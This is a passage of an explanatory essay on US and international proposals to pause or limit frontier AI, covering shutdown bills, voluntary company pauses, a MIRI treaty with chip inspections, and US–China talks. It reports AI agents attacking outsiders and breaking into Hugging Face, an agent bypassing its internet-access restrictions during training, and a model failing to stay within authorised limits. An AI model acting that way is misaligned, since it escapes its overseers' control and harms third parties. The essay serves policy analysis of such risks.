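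### Shutdown orders and outside evaluators

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. Crowell & Moring explain that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. The bill would have changed little in the summer of 2026, when the agents' attacks took much longer to notice than to stop. A switch on the developer's own machines also couldn't stop a copy running elsewhere. The bill would still be useful against a company that refused to stop.

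Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the Sanders and Casar bill, plans a Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist, and punish employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. The ban addresses the route to a loss of control that many people fear most, which a compute cap may miss. But officials would have to decide when AI assistance becomes self-improvement. Anthropic, for example, estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of its research, though its engineers still supervise that work.

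Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed milder measures in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He called for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Coordinating the pace of progress is harder for companies to do alone, partly because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break antitrust law.

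### How long do voluntary pauses last?

Sanders' office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and says that none took meaningful steps to keep that promise. The second claim was already too harsh on September 3, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work in August. OpenAI paused more work later in September.

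| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests, and the riskier settings in which it trains models by reward | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, with no end date announced |

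OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August pauses. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports the September pause, which came after an agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

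These pauses show that a company will sometimes give up income and time for safety, and can do so within days, much faster than any legislature can act. But each company decided what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Each company was also responding to trouble with its own models, which is easier to justify to investors than stopping because a danger might appear later.

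Companies' written promises have been a poor guide to when they stop. According to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026 to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It still paused some training in August. But a company that will stop only when it is well ahead will probably not stop in a close race, when the pressure to take risks is greatest.

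### Would rivals abroad carry on?

The most common objection to a national halt is that developers in other countries would continue. Scher and colleagues largely agree, estimating in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might provide about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might provide a couple of years.

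If American developers stopped, Chinese developers might take longer than six months to close the six-month gap. Distillation and published American methods help them catch up but not pull ahead, and Chinese companies own far less computing power. Their progress would probably slow as they approached the American level, though nobody knows by how much.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders compares the problem to the Cold War, when Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The comparison is a good argument for a treaty but a weaker one for pausing first, since Reagan kept building missiles during the negotiations. Under the bill, the government would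 have to seek agreements abroad, but the American pause would not depend on getting one. Congress could reduce the risk of pausing alone by letting the pause lapse after a fixed period unless China had accepted similar limits.

The objection is weaker against Aguirre's caps, because developers could keep competing below them. It is weakest against reporting and shutdown rules, which slow developers very little.

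### What could a treaty inspector check?

Under the MIRI treaty, monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP and the ban starts at 10^24. If a hospital group wanted to train a medical model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the training run would fall between these two thresholds. It would take about two weeks on 1,000 H100s.

1. The group reports its code, its data and its estimate of the compute to the treaty's technical body. Inspectors can read sensitive data on the group's premises, under supervision, so that no copy leaves the building.
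2. American and Chinese inspectors at the site both have to approve the run. They check that it uses only training methods on an approved list, since an unfamiliar method could be a sign of banned research.
3. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the half-trained model at agreed points, and can pause the training if it finds something alarming.

Any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would already have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors there could count the chips, determine whether they were training a model or running one, and limit the speed of the connections that large training runs need. They would need continuing physical access at first, because checks built into the chips are not yet reliable enough. The draft borrows from existing practice, such as the cameras and sensors that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps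 at nuclear sites. A country that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection at short notice, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can.

Research is much harder to inspect than chips. The draft would restrict work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across distant sites, and on methods that sharply reduce the compute needed for powerful general models. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But an interview can't reveal an idea that a researcher keeps to herself. This part of the plan comes closest to policing thought, and Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

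Scher and colleagues include restrictions on AI research because a compute limit would soon fail without them. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could legally go unmonitored, could complete that training in 22 days. A single discovery can also reduce the compute needed by as much as years of gradual progress. By one estimate they cite, the transformer reduced it by a factor of about seven.

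### Could a country hide its chips?

A small violation would be easy to hide. Eighty H100s running for a year at 40% of their peak could reach 10^24 FLOP, and they would draw only about 110 kilowatts if they used as much power per chip as Colossus 1. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts, which would be much harder to hide from electricity companies and foreign spies. MIRI's low limit therefore has a practical advantage, because a violator could exceed it many times over and still be well short of the largest runs that companies make today.

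That margin depends on finding nearly all existing chips. If inspectors located 99.9% of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 16,000 could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in about six months, assuming one country had them all in one place. Governments would look for them in sales records, power records, satellite images and tips from employees. Scher and colleagues say it is difficult to predict how well this would work.

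The treaty's voting rules are a weakness that better detection would not fix. Its executive council, at first only the United States and China, must act unanimously, and MIRI lists approving challenge inspections among the council's tasks. Either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, so each would keep its own intelligence services and could impose sanctions or, in an emergency, attack a facility that was developing superintelligence.

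A country might also cheat openly. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site like Colossus 1 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days, long before economic sanctions had much effect. The draft requires a year's notice before withdrawal, but a government planning to race ahead would be unlikely to give it. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, which might take a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and accepted that other countries would have less time to react.

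### Do chips pile up during a pause?

During a pause on training larger models, companies could keep buying chips, then use them all at once when the pause ended. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so after a three-year pause a developer might go straight to a run 125 times as large as its last one. If algorithms had also become three times as efficient each year, the new model would be equivalent to one trained with more than 3,000 times the compute. Without the pause, developers would have trained several intermediate models and had a chance to discover their faults.

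This objection is strong against a pause that limits only training and ends on a set date. It is much weaker against MIRI's plan, which also restricts research and supervises chip production, though it lets existing chips accumulate in monitored buildings. A moratorium on new data centres would directly limit how many chips accumulate. Companies that couldn't train larger models might also buy fewer chips, but probably not far fewer, because they still need them to serve customers.

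A law could also raise the limit in steps. Officials might spread a 125-fold increase over a year by allowing three fivefold steps, one every four months, and requiring tests of the new models before the next step. But somebody would have to enforce the steps against companies with enough chips to ignore them, so a government that starts a pause should decide beforehand how it will end.

A later pause would be harder to enforce, because each year without limits adds chips that inspectors would eventually have to find and gives more governments time to build secret sites.

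### Would a halt cost more lives than it saved?

AI might help find cures for diseases, so delaying it could lead to deaths. Suppose more powerful systems would save a million lives a year and a halt postponed them by ten years. The halt would then lead to 10 million deaths, equal to about 0.125% of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the halt would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.125 percentage points.

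The case for a halt depends on both the size of the risk and how much a halt would reduce it. If the risk is 10% and a treaty has a one in ten chance of preventing the disaster, the treaty reduces the risk by one percentage point, which is enough to justify a halt. If the risk is 0.5%, the same treaty reduces it by only 0.05 points, which isn't enough. Scher and colleagues base much of their case on a 10% chance of extinction. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most respondents gave a lower one. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to guessing such probabilities applies here too.

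A halt could preserve some of AI's benefits. The MIRI draft permits medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and other specialised uses, and hospitals could keep the general models they have. A halt would prevent discoveries that require a larger general model. The American bill would sacrifice more benefits than necessary if it does prevent developers from adjusting existing models for uses such as medicine.

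### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect a voluntary moratorium to hold, because armed forces want the same hacking abilities that would trigger it. They also think countries would break a treaty that nobody could verify or back with force. They argue that the major powers can already stop one another. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence could spy on the project, quietly corrupt its training, attack its power or cooling systems, and in an extreme case bomb the data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Burying a data centre to protect it from attack would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, which would give rivals years to interfere.

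Deterrence does not require a treaty, and it would stop a government that ignored its own laws. MIRI's draft also allows force as a last resort, but it sets a compute limit in advance. Under deterrence, a government would have to guess which projects its rivals considered threatening. Hendrycks and colleagues try to reduce the danger with agreed escalation steps, inspections, and data centres built far from cities.

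Sabotage would work best against one large and visible project. It would have been of little use against the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since OpenAI did not know for ten days that its agents were attacking outsiders. Sabotage could also make AI harder to control. A rival that secretly corrupted a model's training might weaken the model's tendency to accept correction, and the developer might not find out before using the model.

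### Why the Trump administration opposes limits

President Trump calls AI "super intelligence" or "SI", and his officials now use the term for all AI, including ordinary chatbots. An American statement about SI therefore usually does not refer to superintelligence as scientists define it.

The Trump administration's first reason for opposing limits on AI is the race with China. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States would keep its lead. His second reason is economic. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he said he was "not going to stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also objects to international control, which he has called a "globalist scheme". One of his executive orders rules out requiring developers to get licences before they release new models,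 though it includes some national security measures.

He doesn't oppose every rule. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, he said they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as willing to accept reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition would probably exclude a halt but could allow reporting or testing requirements.

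Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent adds that American laboratories must stay ahead to defend the country against dangerous Chinese models, which he says are the source of any AI-based attack. But the models that attacked Hugging Face were American. Although American developers may well be the best defence against foreign hackers, a national lead does nothing to stop a company from losing control of its own agents.

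### Where the US–China talks stand

On September 25, 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one calls the talks an "AI Dialogue". *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, published by Mint, reports that the aims also include sharing methods of testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control.

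Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. It is also unclear what counts as a major action, or whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is involved enough. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

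By early December, neither government had announced a limit on training, an exchange of information about large runs, or inspections of data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that Washington was tightening its limits on chips and rented computing.

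Under MIRI's plan, governments would adopt its treaty in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs in advance, and only after that negotiate limits that inspectors could verify. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but the two countries have not yet completed the first. If American officials wanted to go further, advance notice of large runs would be a modest next request, but they would need to know about such runs at home before they could offer it.
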